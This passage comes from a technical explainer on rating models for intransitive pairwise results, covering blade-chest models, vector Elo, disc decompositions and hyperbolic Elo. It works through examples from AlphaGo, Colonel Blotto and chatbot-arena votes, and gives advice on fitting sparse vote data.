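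Prediction is possible when there are few dimensions, because each coordinate then affects a player's results against everybody. Gu and colleagues tested this on simulated results among 100 players. They drew random blades and chests with one to seven dimensions, left out the overall scores, and trained on 500 to 2,000 games, fewer than the 4,950 possible pairs. The blade-chest models predicted new games better than Bradley-Terry. Since the simulated games came from the blade-chest formula, the result shows only that the approach works when its assumption is true. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) provides general theory for the same idea, with proofs of convergence and error bounds for matchup matrices that are close to ones with few dimensions.

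### Fitting blades and chests

The usual way to fit the vectors is stochastic gradient descent, the same result-by-result method that underlies Elo. Suppose A beats B when the model gave A a probability p. The surprise is 1 − p, and the step is a small learning rate multiplied by the surprise. In the inner-product version, leaving out the penalty, the update is:

- A's score rises by the step, and B's falls by the same amount.
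- A's blade gains the step times B's chest, and B's chest gains the step times A's blade.
- A's chest loses the step times B's blade, and B's blade loses the step times A's chest.

A's blade therefore turns toward the chest of the player it has just beaten, while its chest turns away from that player's blade.

The Bradley-Terry model has a convex loss, so any sensible fitting method reaches the same predictions. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that the blade-chest loss is not convex, and that little is known about how many dimensions to use. To see why the loss is not convex, suppose we reverse the sign of every blade and chest vector. The predictions stay the same because each product contains two reversed signs, so the original and reversed solutions have the same loss. But the point halfway between them, where every vector is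 zero, cannot represent a cycle. The loss can be higher there than at either solution, which would be impossible if it were convex. An analyst should therefore fit the model from several random starting points and compare the results.

The loss also weights each matchup by its number of games, so a model can miss a cycle with little increase in loss. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with five players and eight matchups. Six of the matchups have 15 games each, and the favorite wins ten of them. The other two, which close the cycles, have only three games each. A model with a strict order gets the favorite wrong in both, yet its accuracy over all 96 games is 64.6%, compared with 66.7% for a model that gets every favorite right. On an unevenly sampled leaderboard, a real cycle among models that rarely meet would be similarly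 hard to notice in the average accuracy.

### Why a weighted sum of skills is still one score

A more obvious way to use several numbers per player would be to rate separate skills and weight them by importance. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this achieves nothing. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and style 0.4. A has 3 for accuracy and 1 for style, while B has 1 and 2. The log-odds that A beats B are

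0.6 × (3 − 1) + 0.4 × (1 − 2) = 0.8

But A's weighted total is 2.2 and B's is 1.4, which also differ by 0.8. The same is true for any number of skills, as long as the weights are the same in every matchup. A leaderboard that combined ratings for coding, writing and mathematics with fixed weights still couldn't represent a cycle.

The weights have to depend on the opponent. If they depend only on the voter, each voter still has one score per model, and cycles can appear only after the votes are pooled, as in Condorcet's example.

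### The rotation term in vector Elo

In vector Elo, the opponent's own numbers serve as the weights. The simplest version gives each player a score and two further numbers, u and v:

log-odds that A beats B = A's score − B's score + (A's u × B's v) − (B's u × A's v)

The last two terms are the expression Tang and colleagues tested on Arena votes. Against B, A's u is weighted by B's v, and A's v by minus B's u. Against C, the weights are C's v and minus C's u.

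Each player's pair (u, v) can be drawn as an arrow from the origin of a plane. The added term is then the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from A's arrow to B's. It is zero if the arrows point in the same or opposite directions, and largest if B's arrow is a quarter turn counterclockwise from A's. The term gives each player an advantage over players whose arrows are less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own, and a disadvantage against those on the other side. Three players with arrows of equal length, a third of a turn apart, form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

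Statisticians used such diagrams long before vector Elo. The R manual page for the plotting function *plot.skewsymmetry* traces the method to Gower's 1977 work and says to compare areas instead of distances. The relevant area is the triangle formed by two players' points and the center, and the term in vector Elo is twice that area, with a sign for direction. If two players' points lie close together, the triangle is small and the match is nearly even, apart from any difference in their scores.

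The extra numbers come in pairs because the term must change sign when A and B swap places. With one extra number per player, the product of A's number and B's is the same in either order. Two numbers allow the subtraction in the formula, which gives the sign change. A third adds nothing, because the rank of a matrix whose entries change sign in this way (its number of independent dimensions) is always even. A fourth allows a second arrow in a separate plane, whose term is added to the first.

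Vector Elo is the inner-product blade-chest model in different notation, where u is a one-dimensional blade and v is a one-dimensional chest. Duan and colleagues make the connection for any number of dimensions by stacking a player's blade on top of its chest to form one longer vector. A blade-chest model with d dimensions has the same formula as vector Elo with 2d extra numbers per player.

The results used earlier to explain the Hodge decomposition (A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 55%) also show how vector Elo works. These ratings reproduce all three win rates:

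| Model | Score | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.215 | 0.696 | 0 |
| B | −0.147 | 0 | 0.696 |
| C | −0.068 | −0.696 | −0.696 |

For A against B, the scores contribute 0.362 and the arrows add 0.696 × 0.696 = 0.484. The total is 0.846, which corresponds to a 70% win probability for A.

Vector Elo with one arrow per player can fit any win rates among three or four players, so a perfect fit to that few players means little. Some changes to the coordinates leave every prediction the same, such as rotating all the arrows by the same angle, or doubling every u and halving every v. Allowing for these changes, the model has 3n − 6 free parameters for n ≥ 3 players.

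| Players | Matchups | Free numbers, one score each | Free numbers, score and arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 18 |
| 129 | 8,256 | 128 | 381 |

With the 129 models in the large Arena log, the arrows are far less able to reproduce individual results. Because the coordinates can be changed, a model's u also has no meaning by itself, so labeling it "coding" or "style" based on one fit would be a mistake.

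Balduzzi and colleagues recommend extracting the scores first and fitting the arrows only to the cyclic component. The scores then still measure average performance, though estimating scores and arrows together could sometimes give a closer fit. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) instead decomposes the full matchup matrix, without separate scores.

### Updating the ratings after a game

Vector Elo updates its scores as ordinary Elo does, except that the prediction includes the arrows. It also changes both arrows. Let the error be the result (1 if A wins, 0 if B wins) minus the predicted probability that A wins, and let the step be the learning rate times the error. Then:

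- A's u changes by +step × B's v, and A's v by −step × B's u.
- B's u changes by −step × A's v, and B's v by +step × A's u.

All four changes use the values from before the game. Suppose A and B have equal scores, A's arrow is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). The predicted log-odds are 1, so A has a 73% chance of winning. If B wins, the error is −0.73. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both scores and arrows, A's score falls by 0.073 and B's rises by the same amount. A's u and B's v both fall from 1 to 0.927. The new log-odds are −0.146 + 0.927², or about 0.71, so A's chance in a rematch is 67%. The changes in score affect predictions against every future opponent equally, while the effect of the changes in the arrows depends on the direction of the opponent's arrow. In Balduzzi and colleagues' published code, the learning rate for scores is 16 times that for arrows.

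The vectors cannot all start at zero. Each change is a multiple of the opponent's numbers, so they would stay at zero and the system would remain ordinary Elo. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) also proves that if all players start with the same nonzero vector, the system never uses more than one pair of dimensions. The guide recommends random starting values, whereas in ordinary Elo every player can start with the same rating.

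The same dependence on the opponent's numbers can make the arrows shrink or grow out of control. In the guide's example, two players have no scores, and their arrows are (x, 0) and (0, x), with x small and positive. Each win by the first player multiplies x by about 1 + η/2, where η is the learning rate, and each loss multiplies it by about 1 − η/2. A loss followed by a win leaves x slightly smaller, so the first player must win more than half its games for x to grow. With a learning rate of 0.9, the threshold is about 62%. In the guide's simulation, the first player had a true win rate of 60%, and the arrows shrank toward zero, so the model predicted an even match.

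Reducing the learning rate to 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 51.3%. That would be low enough for many games, but some of the cycles reported among image generators have win rates of 51% or 52%. To fix this, the guide divides each step by a measure of the two arrows' combined length, which keeps the step size bounded. It hypothesizes that faulty updates largely explain why vector Elo has routinely predicted worse than Elo.

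The vectors can also end up representing differences in overall strength, which the scores are meant to capture. If every player's v equals 1, the added term is A's u minus B's u, which is an ordinary score difference. Balduzzi and colleagues specify constraints that prevent this, but their published update code doesn't enforce them. A leaderboard showing only the scores from such a fit could rank players in the wrong order.

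The analyst can correct this after fitting by moving the center of the plane to the average of all the arrows:

1. Calculate the average u and the average v over all players.
2. Add (player's u × average v) − (average u × player's v) to each player's score.
3. Subtract the averages from each player's u and v.

The correction leaves every prediction unchanged and makes the scores the row averages of the predicted matchup matrix. In the earlier invented example of a clear order without additivity, models A, B and C had arrows of (0.5, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and no scores. The correction gives them scores of 1.00, 0.17 and −1.17, which show the order. The new arrows supply the remainder, which has a magnitude of 0.33 for each pair.

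For chatbots, an analyst can fit all the votes at once, as LMSYS did when it replaced Elo, instead of updating the ratings after each game. The analyst still needs random starting values and a limit on the number of dimensions.

### AlphaGo and Zen

Balduzzi and colleagues tested vector Elo on the cycle among Go programs. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues had already identified this cycle in results from AlphaGo's development (*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, 2018). AlphaGo used a policy network to propose moves, a value network to evaluate positions, and rollouts, which are fast simulated games. DeepMind tested versions with different combinations of these components against one another and against older programs, including the commercial program Zen.

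Tuyls and colleagues found no cycles among the AlphaGo versions alone. A cycle appeared when they compared Zen with two of those versions, one with only a value network and one with only a policy network. When they simulated a population in which programs that win more become more common, none of the three took over, and their shares kept circling around a mixture. The cycle did not affect first place, because the AlphaGo version with all three components beat every other program in the comparison.

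Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo and the simplest vector Elo, which gives each player one arrow, to seven versions of AlphaGo and one other program, Zen. The results for the three programs in the cycle were as follows.

| Matchup | Actual win rate | Elo | Vector Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network over policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

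Vector Elo predicts the right favorite in all three matchups. It also fits the full set of eight programs better: the Frobenius norm of the error, the square root of the summed squared errors in the table of win probabilities, falls from 0.85 to 0.35. Across the 56 entries for distinct programs, the typical error drops from about 11 percentage points to 5.

The log loss falls from 1.41 for Elo to 1.27 for vector Elo. Balduzzi and colleagues do not state the scale of these figures, but the figures cannot be averages per game in nats, because predicting a 50% chance for each side would give a log loss of only 0.69. The difference is therefore not 140 millinats per game, and it is not comparable with results on Arena votes.

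Balduzzi and colleagues compared the two rating systems on the same win rates used to fit them. The improvement therefore shows that one arrow per program can describe these results compactly, but not that it can predict a matchup between programs that have never played each other. Vector Elo has 18 free parameters to fit 28 win rates, while Elo has seven, so vector Elo would fit more closely even if the departures from Elo were pure chance.

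Chance could also explain the cycle. The 95% interval for the value-network program's win rate against Zen runs from 12% to 77%, which is consistent with two wins in five games. The intervals for the other two matchups lie above 50%, at 52% to 84% for the value network over the policy network and 65% to 100% for the policy network over Zen. But a cycle needs all three results, and the games do not establish that Zen was better than the value-network program. This cycle fails the same noise test as the early chat triple from Arena.

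Tuyls and colleagues also describe a cycle that does not depend on sampling, in the game Colonel Blotto. Two players each divide 100 troops among five battlefields, and whoever has more troops on a battlefield wins it. The winner of the most battlefields wins the game. Thousands of possible divisions exist, and people playing on Facebook often chose these three:

| Division of troops | Beats | Win rate |
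|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 10, 10, 35, 35, 10 | 100% |
| 10, 10, 35, 35, 10 | 1, 32, 33, 1, 33 | 90% |
| 1, 32, 33, 1, 33 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100% |

The win rates are averages over all the ways of assigning the numbers to battlefields, so they follow from the rules alone. An even split wins three battlefields against the split that concentrates its troops on two, but loses three to the split that concentrates them on three. More play would not remove this dependence on the opponent, which blade-chest models and vector Elo can represent.

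## Disc decompositions and results that are transitive but not additive

In vector Elo, the scores represent the order of the players and the arrows represent what the scores cannot explain. Arrows can also represent an order by themselves, as they did for the three invented models without scores. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) use this fact in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* to build a rating system that drops the separate scores and describes the whole matchup matrix with arrows. They focus mainly on results that have a clear order but are not additive.

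### The disc game

The disc game gives each player a point (u, v) in a plane and no score, which leaves only the arrow term of vector Elo:

log-odds that A beats B = (A's u × B's v) − (A's v × B's u)

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues introduced the disc game, in which each player is a point on a disc. They call a game transitive only when its results are additive. Bertrand and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any results with a consistent order.

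As before, this term is twice the area of the triangle between the two players' points and the origin. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) note in *Disc Game Dynamics* that a player at the origin ties with everyone, because the triangle has no area, and that results are additive exactly when all the players lie on one straight line. If the distance between two players on the line is the base of their triangle, the height is the line's distance from the origin. This height is the same for every pair, so the log-odds depend only on how far apart the players are along the line.

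When the players are not on a line, the log-odds around a loop of players add up to twice the area the loop encloses, with a sign that depends on the loop's direction. The invented models A, B and C from earlier had points (0.5, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), which form a triangle with an area of 0.5. The log-odds are 0.5 for A against B, 1.0 for B against C and −2.5 for C against A, which sum to −1.0.

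### Why a disc is either transitive or cyclic

The convex hull of the players' points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the results are fully transitive if the origin lies outside this region and fully cyclic if it lies inside. Fully cyclic means that a single cycle runs through all the players.

Sorting the players by the direction of their arrows shows why. As in vector Elo, a player has the advantage over every opponent whose arrow is less than half a turn counterclockwise from the player's own.

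- If the origin is outside the hull, all the arrows fit within half a turn. The player furthest clockwise beats everyone, the next beats everyone except the first, and so on.
- If the origin is inside, the arrows point all the way around, and no gap between neighboring arrows is as large as half a turn. Each player therefore beats the next one counterclockwise, and the last player beats the first.

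The argument leaves out exact ties. If the origin lies on the edge of the hull, Bertrand and colleagues move the points very slightly.

If many players are spaced evenly around a circle, the disc is fully cyclic, but only about a quarter of all possible threes form a cycle, and the rest have an ordinary order. One player near the origin can also change the classification. Suppose model D, at (0.02, −0.1), joins A, B and C. D beats A 52% of the time, is almost exactly even with B, and loses to C 52% of the time. The results among A, B and C are unchanged, with A still beating C 92% of the time. But adding D puts the origin inside the hull, which changes the disc from fully transitive to fully cyclic, even though thousands of votes could barely distinguish D's matchups from even.

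### Strength and consistency

If a disc is transitive, all its arrows fit within half a turn, so an analyst can rotate the plane, which does not affect the predictions, until every arrow points upward and every v is positive. With every v positive, the formula can be rewritten by taking out the two v's:

log-odds that A beats B = A's v × B's v × (A's u/A's v − B's u/B's v)

Bertrand and colleagues call u/v a player's strength and v its consistency. The stronger player is always the favorite, and the two consistencies determine by how much. The invented models have these values:

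| Model | u | v (consistency) | u/v (strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 |

For A against C, the log-odds are 2 × 1 × 1.25 = 2.5, as before. If A's consistency were 1, they would be 1.25. A more consistent player beats weaker players more often and loses to stronger ones more often, so there are fewer upsets. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every player has a consistency of 1.

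For chatbots, low consistency could describe a model whose answers are excellent on some prompts and poor on others, so that its votes stay fairly close to even against any opponent. But each model has only one consistency, which affects all its matchups, so it cannot make votes more decisive only between sibling models, the pattern Bakshi and colleagues find on Arena.

### A player that beats everyone but is not ranked first

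Consider three players. Player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. The order is clearly 1, 2, 3. If all pairs play equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, and therefore the Elo ratings, give these predictions:

| Matchup | Actual win rate | One score per player | One disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 55% | 39% | 55% |
| 1 over 3 | 55% | 71% | 55% |
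| 2 over 3 | 95% | 79% | 95% |

Elo ranks player 2 first, about 77 points above player 1, for the same reason as in Xing's example. The ratings reproduce each player's total wins, and player 2 wins 70% of its games overall while player 1 wins 55%. Bertrand and colleagues study the family of examples that includes this one, where player 1 beats both others with probability γ and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Comparing total wins shows that Elo puts player 2 first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. With γ at 55%, player 2 needs to beat player 3 more than 65% of the time. If γ is above two thirds, Elo always puts player 1 first.

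One disc fits all three win rates. These are two of the many sets of values that do so:

| Player | Strength | Consistency | Strength in another fit | Consistency in that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 0.10 | 2.51 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 2.47 | 2.43 | 6.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

For player 1 against player 2, the first fit gives 0.10 × 2.47 × (2.01 − 1.19) = 0.20, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. Both fits rank player 1 first, and so must every exact fit with positive consistencies, because the stronger player is always the favorite. The sizes of the numbers are much less meaningful, since the two fits make identical predictions even though player 1 is a tenth as consistent as player 3 in one and twice as consistent in the other. A leaderboard that published consistencies would need a rule for choosing among equivalent fits, just as it needs a rule for setting the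 average score.

As with vector Elo, a perfect fit to so few players is little evidence for the model. If equivalent fits are counted as one, a single disc has 2n − 3 free parameters for n players, so here it has three parameters to fit three matchups.

Whether Elo's ranking is wrong depends on what the ranking is for. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that a player's average log-odds against a pool of opponents equal its log-odds against one imaginary opponent at the pool's average point. In this example, the averages over the three-player pool are 0.13 for player 1 and 0.91 for player 2. Someone who wants the player most likely to beat a randomly chosen opponent should pick player 2, whom Elo rates higher. Ranking by strength instead orders the players by who beats whom, which puts player 1 first although its wins are narrow.

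### Splitting a matchup matrix into several discs

A sum of discs can represent any matchup matrix, though a single disc cannot always do so. Each player has a separate point in each disc, and the log-odds from all the discs are added. For n players, n/2 discs are always enough, rounded down if n is odd. The normal or Schur decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, finds the discs in order of size. The largest disc accounts for as much of the sum of squared log-odds as any one disc can, the next accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

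The number of discs needed depends on the pattern of results, not the length of the cycles. Nine players spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle of nine and need only one disc. But if each of nine players beats only the next one and ties with the others, a rank formula in the 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues implies that the cycle needs four discs.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one disc in the decomposition can be transitive. Their argument relies on the method producing orthogonal discs. If we multiply each player's v value in one disc by their v value in another and add up the products, the total is zero. The same is true for the u values, and for one disc's u values against another's v values.

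1. Suppose two of the discs are transitive.
2. Rotate each of them until all its v values are positive. The lists from different discs remain orthogonal, because rotation only mixes u and v within a disc.
3. The products of two lists of positive numbers are all positive, so their total cannot be zero. With the lists (1, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2), for example, it is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

This contradiction rules out a second transitive disc. Bertrand and colleagues therefore classify a whole game as transitive if its largest disc is transitive. By this standard, chess on the website Lichess is transitive once each pair of players has enough games, and professional StarCraft II is less clearly transitive.

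In some games, the axes of a disc can be interpreted. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues cite an analysis of Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, in which the axes correspond to a player's honesty and skepticism in betting. That analysis could use the players' strategies, but a record of votes between chatbots contains nothing equivalent.

### How the three families are related

Blade-chest models, vector Elo and disc decompositions all assume that the matchup matrix has low rank, meaning a few numbers per player generate all the entries. A score difference is a disc with every v fixed at 1, so vector Elo with one arrow is a sum of two discs. A blade-chest model without scores is a sum of ordinary discs, one for each dimension. The table gives the number of free parameters for the 129 models in the large Arena log, after allowing for equivalent fits.

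| Rating model | Structure | Numbers stored per player | Free numbers for 129 players | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | One disc with every v fixed at 1 | 1 | 128 | 2 |
| One disc, or blade-chest with one dimension and no scores | One unrestricted disc | 2 | 255 | 2 |
| Vector Elo with one arrow, or blade-chest with one dimension and scores | One disc with every v fixed at 1, plus one unrestricted disc | 3 | 381 | 4 |
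| Two discs, or blade-chest with two dimensions and no scores | Two unrestricted discs | 4 | 506 | 4 |

The model in each row can represent any results that the model in the row above it can. In particular, vector Elo can represent any results that a single disc can, since its scores may all be zero. A single disc needs only one extra number per player to describe an order without additivity, while vector Elo uses two. However, a single disc has to be either transitive or cyclic, so it cannot represent a few cycles among players who otherwise have a clear order. Vector Elo can represent these cycles because a large gap in scores outweighs the arrows.

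The families also differ in the constraints that make their numbers interpretable. Vector Elo, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues define it, requires the arrows to be orthogonal to the scores and to average zero, so that the scores measure average performance. The disc decomposition requires the discs to be orthogonal to one another and gives no disc a special role. Blade-chest models have no such constraints, and *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* criticizes them for having many more parameters than they need. That paper's own model limits the total size of the discs instead of fixing their number, so it can include many weak influences along with a few strong ones. This limit also makes the fitting problem convex, so there is no need to try several random starting points.

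### From a pure Elo game to a pure disc game

Bertrand and colleagues compared the models on artificial games, which they made by averaging the log-odds from a game that follows Elo exactly and a fully cyclic disc game, with different weights. They then hid 20% of the matchups, fitted each model to the rest and measured its errors on the hidden ones. The table shows their mean squared errors converted to typical errors in percentage points of win probability.

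| Weight on the Elo game | Elo | One disc | Two discs | Vector Elo as fitted in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 5 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5 | 19 |
| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2 | 12 |
| 0% | 28 | 0.2 | under 0.1 | 7 |

One disc can handle both the pure Elo game, where it recovers a consistency of 1 for every player, and the pure cycle. In mixtures where the additive part has half the weight or more, it barely improves on Elo. The mixtures have rank four and one disc has only rank two, so a disc that fits the order cannot also represent the cycle. Two discs could in theory reproduce every mixture exactly, so their remaining errors of two to five points must come from the fitting procedure, which finds the discs one at a time.

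The last column is a misleading measure of vector Elo. Each mixture is a score difference plus one disc, which is exactly the form of vector Elo with one arrow. But the version tested here subtracts differences in average win rate and fits the arrows to the remaining win probabilities by least squares, whereas the original definition uses log-odds. This explains how its predictions can be off by five points on a game that ordinary Elo predicts almost perfectly. The test also used exact probabilities, so it shows which patterns each model can represent but not how accurate the model is when fitted to a limited number of votes.

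### When the largest disc gets the order wrong

The disc decomposition corrects Elo's order in the three-player example, but not in every case. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, give a four-player example in which player 1 beats everyone, 2 beats 3 and 4, and 3 beats 4. They fitted Elo, a single disc, and their own alternative called hyperbolic Elo.

| Matchup | Actual win rate | Elo | One disc | Hyperbolic Elo |
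|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 94% | 78% | 91% | 57% |
| 1 over 3 | 60% | 66% | 64% | 58% |
| 1 over 4 | 73% | 82% | 77% | 100% |
| 2 over 3 | 53% | 35% | 40% | 50.2% |
| 2 over 4 | 53% | 55% | 59% | 54% |
| 3 over 4 | 81% | 70% | 57% | 54% |

Elo and the disc both rank player 3 above player 2. The disc's order is transitive but wrong, because the decomposition chooses the disc that best fits the size of the margins, even if that reverses a close result. The scores in vector Elo also reverse the two players. Adding a second disc, or vector Elo's arrow, would make all six predictions exact, but ranking the players by the strengths or the scores would still give the wrong order.

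Vadori and Savani also construct a transitive game with five players. They decompose its win probabilities, instead of its log-odds, into two cyclic discs and no transitive one. Classifying the game by its largest disc would therefore label it cyclic, even though it contains no cycle. They describe such cases as rare, and this one is extreme, because six of its ten matchups have win rates of 50.5% and three of the others have win rates of 99.5%. Distinguishing 50.5% from an even match would take about 38,000 votes on a pair.

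Hyperbolic Elo avoids reversals by shrinking large margins before it computes the ratings. It doubles each win probability and subtracts 1, so an even match becomes 0, and then applies an S-shaped function that flattens large values. If the flattening is strong enough, a narrow win counts almost as much as an overwhelming one. A player's total then depends on how many opponents it beats, and in a transitive game those totals give the correct order. Reversing the function afterward turns the ratings back into win probabilities.

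In the example, hyperbolic Elo picks the right favorite in all six matchups, but it gives player 1 a 57% chance of beating player 2 when the actual rate is 94%, and it treats player 1 as certain to beat player 4. Elo's order is also defensible, since player 3 wins 56% of its games overall and player 2 wins only 37%.

The full method, which Vadori and Savani call ordinal potential-based rating, is designed to predict both the winners and the margins. A neural network learns a rating for each player and a set of cyclic discs, mainly to predict the correct winners. It separately learns one or more increasing functions that convert the resulting values into win probabilities. These functions can adjust the margins without changing which player is favored.

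Players in the same cycle receive the same rating, so the method produces tiers. Among 20 versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, it gave seven players their own ratings, gave 12 players in one large cycle the same rating, and put one player, which lost to all the others, at the bottom. Across nine games, it correctly identified the winner in 95% to 99% of matchups, compared with 92% to 99% for the disc decomposition and 71% to 93% for Elo. These figures include the 90% of matchups used for fitting.

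The ratings also changed less when a player was duplicated, as can happen when a lab enters several versions of one model. Vadori and Savani added a copy of player 4 to the four-player example and rescaled each set of ratings to run from 0 to 1. Player 3 beats player 4 heavily, and its rating rose from 0.56 to 0.66 under Elo and from 0.48 to 0.59 in disc strength, but only moved from 0.31 to 0.30 under their method.

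For leaderboard votes, the emphasis on winners is also a weakness, because the winner of a close matchup is the part of the matrix that votes determine least reliably. If one model truly wins 53% of its votes against another, as player 2 does against player 3, a sample of 100 votes will show the wrong winner about a quarter of the time. A method that prioritizes the direction of each result over its size would then give the most weight to reproducing the results most likely to be noise. Elo and the disc decomposition are less sensitive to such errors, because changing an observed win rate from 51% to 49% hardly affects their fit.

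## Choosing the number of dimensions and fitting sparse votes

Votes are spread unevenly across pairs of language models. In the large Arena log, only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 models have at least 50 votes that were not ties, according to Bakshi and colleagues. A rating system has to predict results for most of the other pairs from these, and the more numbers it gives each model, the more easily it fits chance results as if they were real differences.

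### Preparing the votes

The analyst first sets some votes aside for validation and testing, then merges the rest into a table that lists, for each pair of models, the number of votes, n, and the number of wins for the first model, y. The rating systems described so far lose nothing by this, because their predictions depend only on which two models are being compared. But merging treats the votes on a pair as independent, and Bakshi and colleagues found that the totals on the large log have 1.71 times the variance that independent votes would produce. If correlated votes are the cause, 100 votes carry about as much information as 58 independent ones.

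It is tempting to convert each pair's win rate to log-odds and decompose the result with linear algebra. On sparse data this fails, because a model that has won all three of its votes against another has infinite log-odds. Bertrand and colleagues fit the probabilities directly with the log loss instead. If the rating system predicts that the first model wins with probability p, the pair contributes

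−[y ln p + (n − y) ln(1 − p)]

A prediction of 80% after three wins in three votes gives a finite loss of 0.67, and a pair with no votes contributes nothing. Bertrand and colleagues fit one disc at a time in alternating steps. When every v is fixed, the log-odds are linear in the u values, so finding the best u values is an ordinary logistic regression. They then fix the u values, solve for v, and repeat. Each step is easy, but the whole problem is not convex.

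Even with the log loss, a model that has won all its votes has no finite best score. The loss keeps falling as the score rises, so the analyst must either remove the model or add a penalty on large values.

Ties need a rule too. The analyst can drop them, count each as half a win, or model them as a third outcome. Davidson's model of 1970 does the last of these, with the three outcomes in the proportions

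A wins : tie : B wins = e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2)

Here d is the log-odds from any rating system and ν sets how common ties are. How ties are handled can change the findings. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much larger the log-odds between two versions of one model are than the scores imply. Their estimate was 37% with ties dropped, 21% with Davidson's model and 19% with ties counted as half wins. It was 43% when they counted only plain ties, and not "both are bad", in Davidson's model. Rating systems are therefore comparable only if they use the same tie rule.

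### Which votes carry information about cycles

One score per model takes 129 numbers. Giving each model two arrows, with two numbers per arrow, adds 516, for a total of 645. Only 630 of these are free, because different sets of values can give the same predictions. That is far fewer than the 8,256 pairs of models, but the comparison makes the arrows look easier to fit than they are, because most of the information in the votes concerns the scores.

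Only closed loops of compared pairs provide information about cycles, because scores can fit any results perfectly when there are no loops. When votes connect all the models, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of models, plus one. Xing's 74 pairs among 32 Arena models therefore contain 43 independent loops, compared with 465 if votes covered every pair. The 2,650 pairs in the large log contain 2,522 independent loops, out of a possible 8,128.

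The pair with the fewest votes limits how precisely a loop can be measured. Suppose A vs. B and B vs. C have 10,000 votes each, but A vs. C has only 20. If all three matchups are close, the sum of the log-odds around the loop has a standard error of 0.45. Sixty votes on each pair, or 180 in total, would give the same precision as these 20,020. Votes in lopsided matchups also give less information about the log-odds. When one model wins 90% of the time, a vote gives only 36% as much information as it would in an even matchup.

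As a rule of thumb, each extra parameter fitted without a penalty adds about 1/(2N) to the log loss on new votes, where N is the number of training votes. Xing estimated that using single scores adds about 0.9 millinats per vote to the log loss on 15,001 votes. Fitting all 43 loops in those votes would remove that loss but add about 43/30,002, or 1.4 millinats, so predictions would get worse.

The large log has 1.14 million votes on its 2,650 pairs. With that many votes, fitting two arrows per model would add only about 0.2 millinats of error, which capturing a quarter of a misfit the size of Xing's would offset. Fitting a separate number for every loop would add 1.1 millinats, again more than the misfit. These figures apply to new votes on pairs already in the log, and the errors can be much larger on pairs that have never been compared.

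### Penalties and validation

A penalty lets the analyst try several dimensions without accepting everything they can fit. The usual choice, called a ridge penalty, adds a constant λ times the sum of the squared extra numbers to the loss. Like Chen and Joachims's penalty, it brings the model closer to Bradley-Terry as λ grows, provided that it leaves the scores alone. The analyst can then proceed as follows:

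1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the training votes as a baseline.
2. Fit one, two and three arrows per model, each with a range of values of λ and several random starting points.
3. Choose the combination with the lowest log loss on the validation votes, preferring fewer arrows when the difference is within sampling error.
4. Refit that combination to the training and validation votes together.
5. Compute its log loss on the test votes once.

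Keeping the test votes separate matters because the possible gains are so small. When Bakshi and colleagues tuned their flexible models on the test votes, the measured gains changed by up to 0.4 millinats per vote. When tuned on separate votes, none of those models gained more than 0.2 millinats per vote overall.

### Why the extra numbers are not skills

As with vector Elo, different coordinates can give identical predictions, so we cannot interpret the coordinates as named skills. In the earlier three-model cycle, adding 2v to each model's u leaves every prediction unchanged because the added terms cancel in the formula.

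| Model | Original u | v | New u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.696 | 0 | 0.696 |
| B | 0 | 0.696 | 1.392 |
| C | −0.696 | −0.696 | −2.088 |

A has the highest u in the original fit, and B has the highest in the new one. If u meant coding ability, the best coder would depend on an arbitrary choice that more votes couldn't settle. A ridge penalty rules out some of these changes by penalizing long arrows, but rotating all the arrows together doesn't change their lengths, so the direction of the axes remains arbitrary. With two arrows per model, some changes also mix the numbers in one plane with those in the other. Only the predicted win rates in the fit are meaningful. An analyst who wants a coding rating should fit the coding votes separately.

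### A majority vote over three attributes

Models other than arrows can also need several starting points. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahul Makhijani and Johan Ugander prove that if a model predicts each matchup from the two players' own numbers and can represent a cycle, its log loss is not convex.

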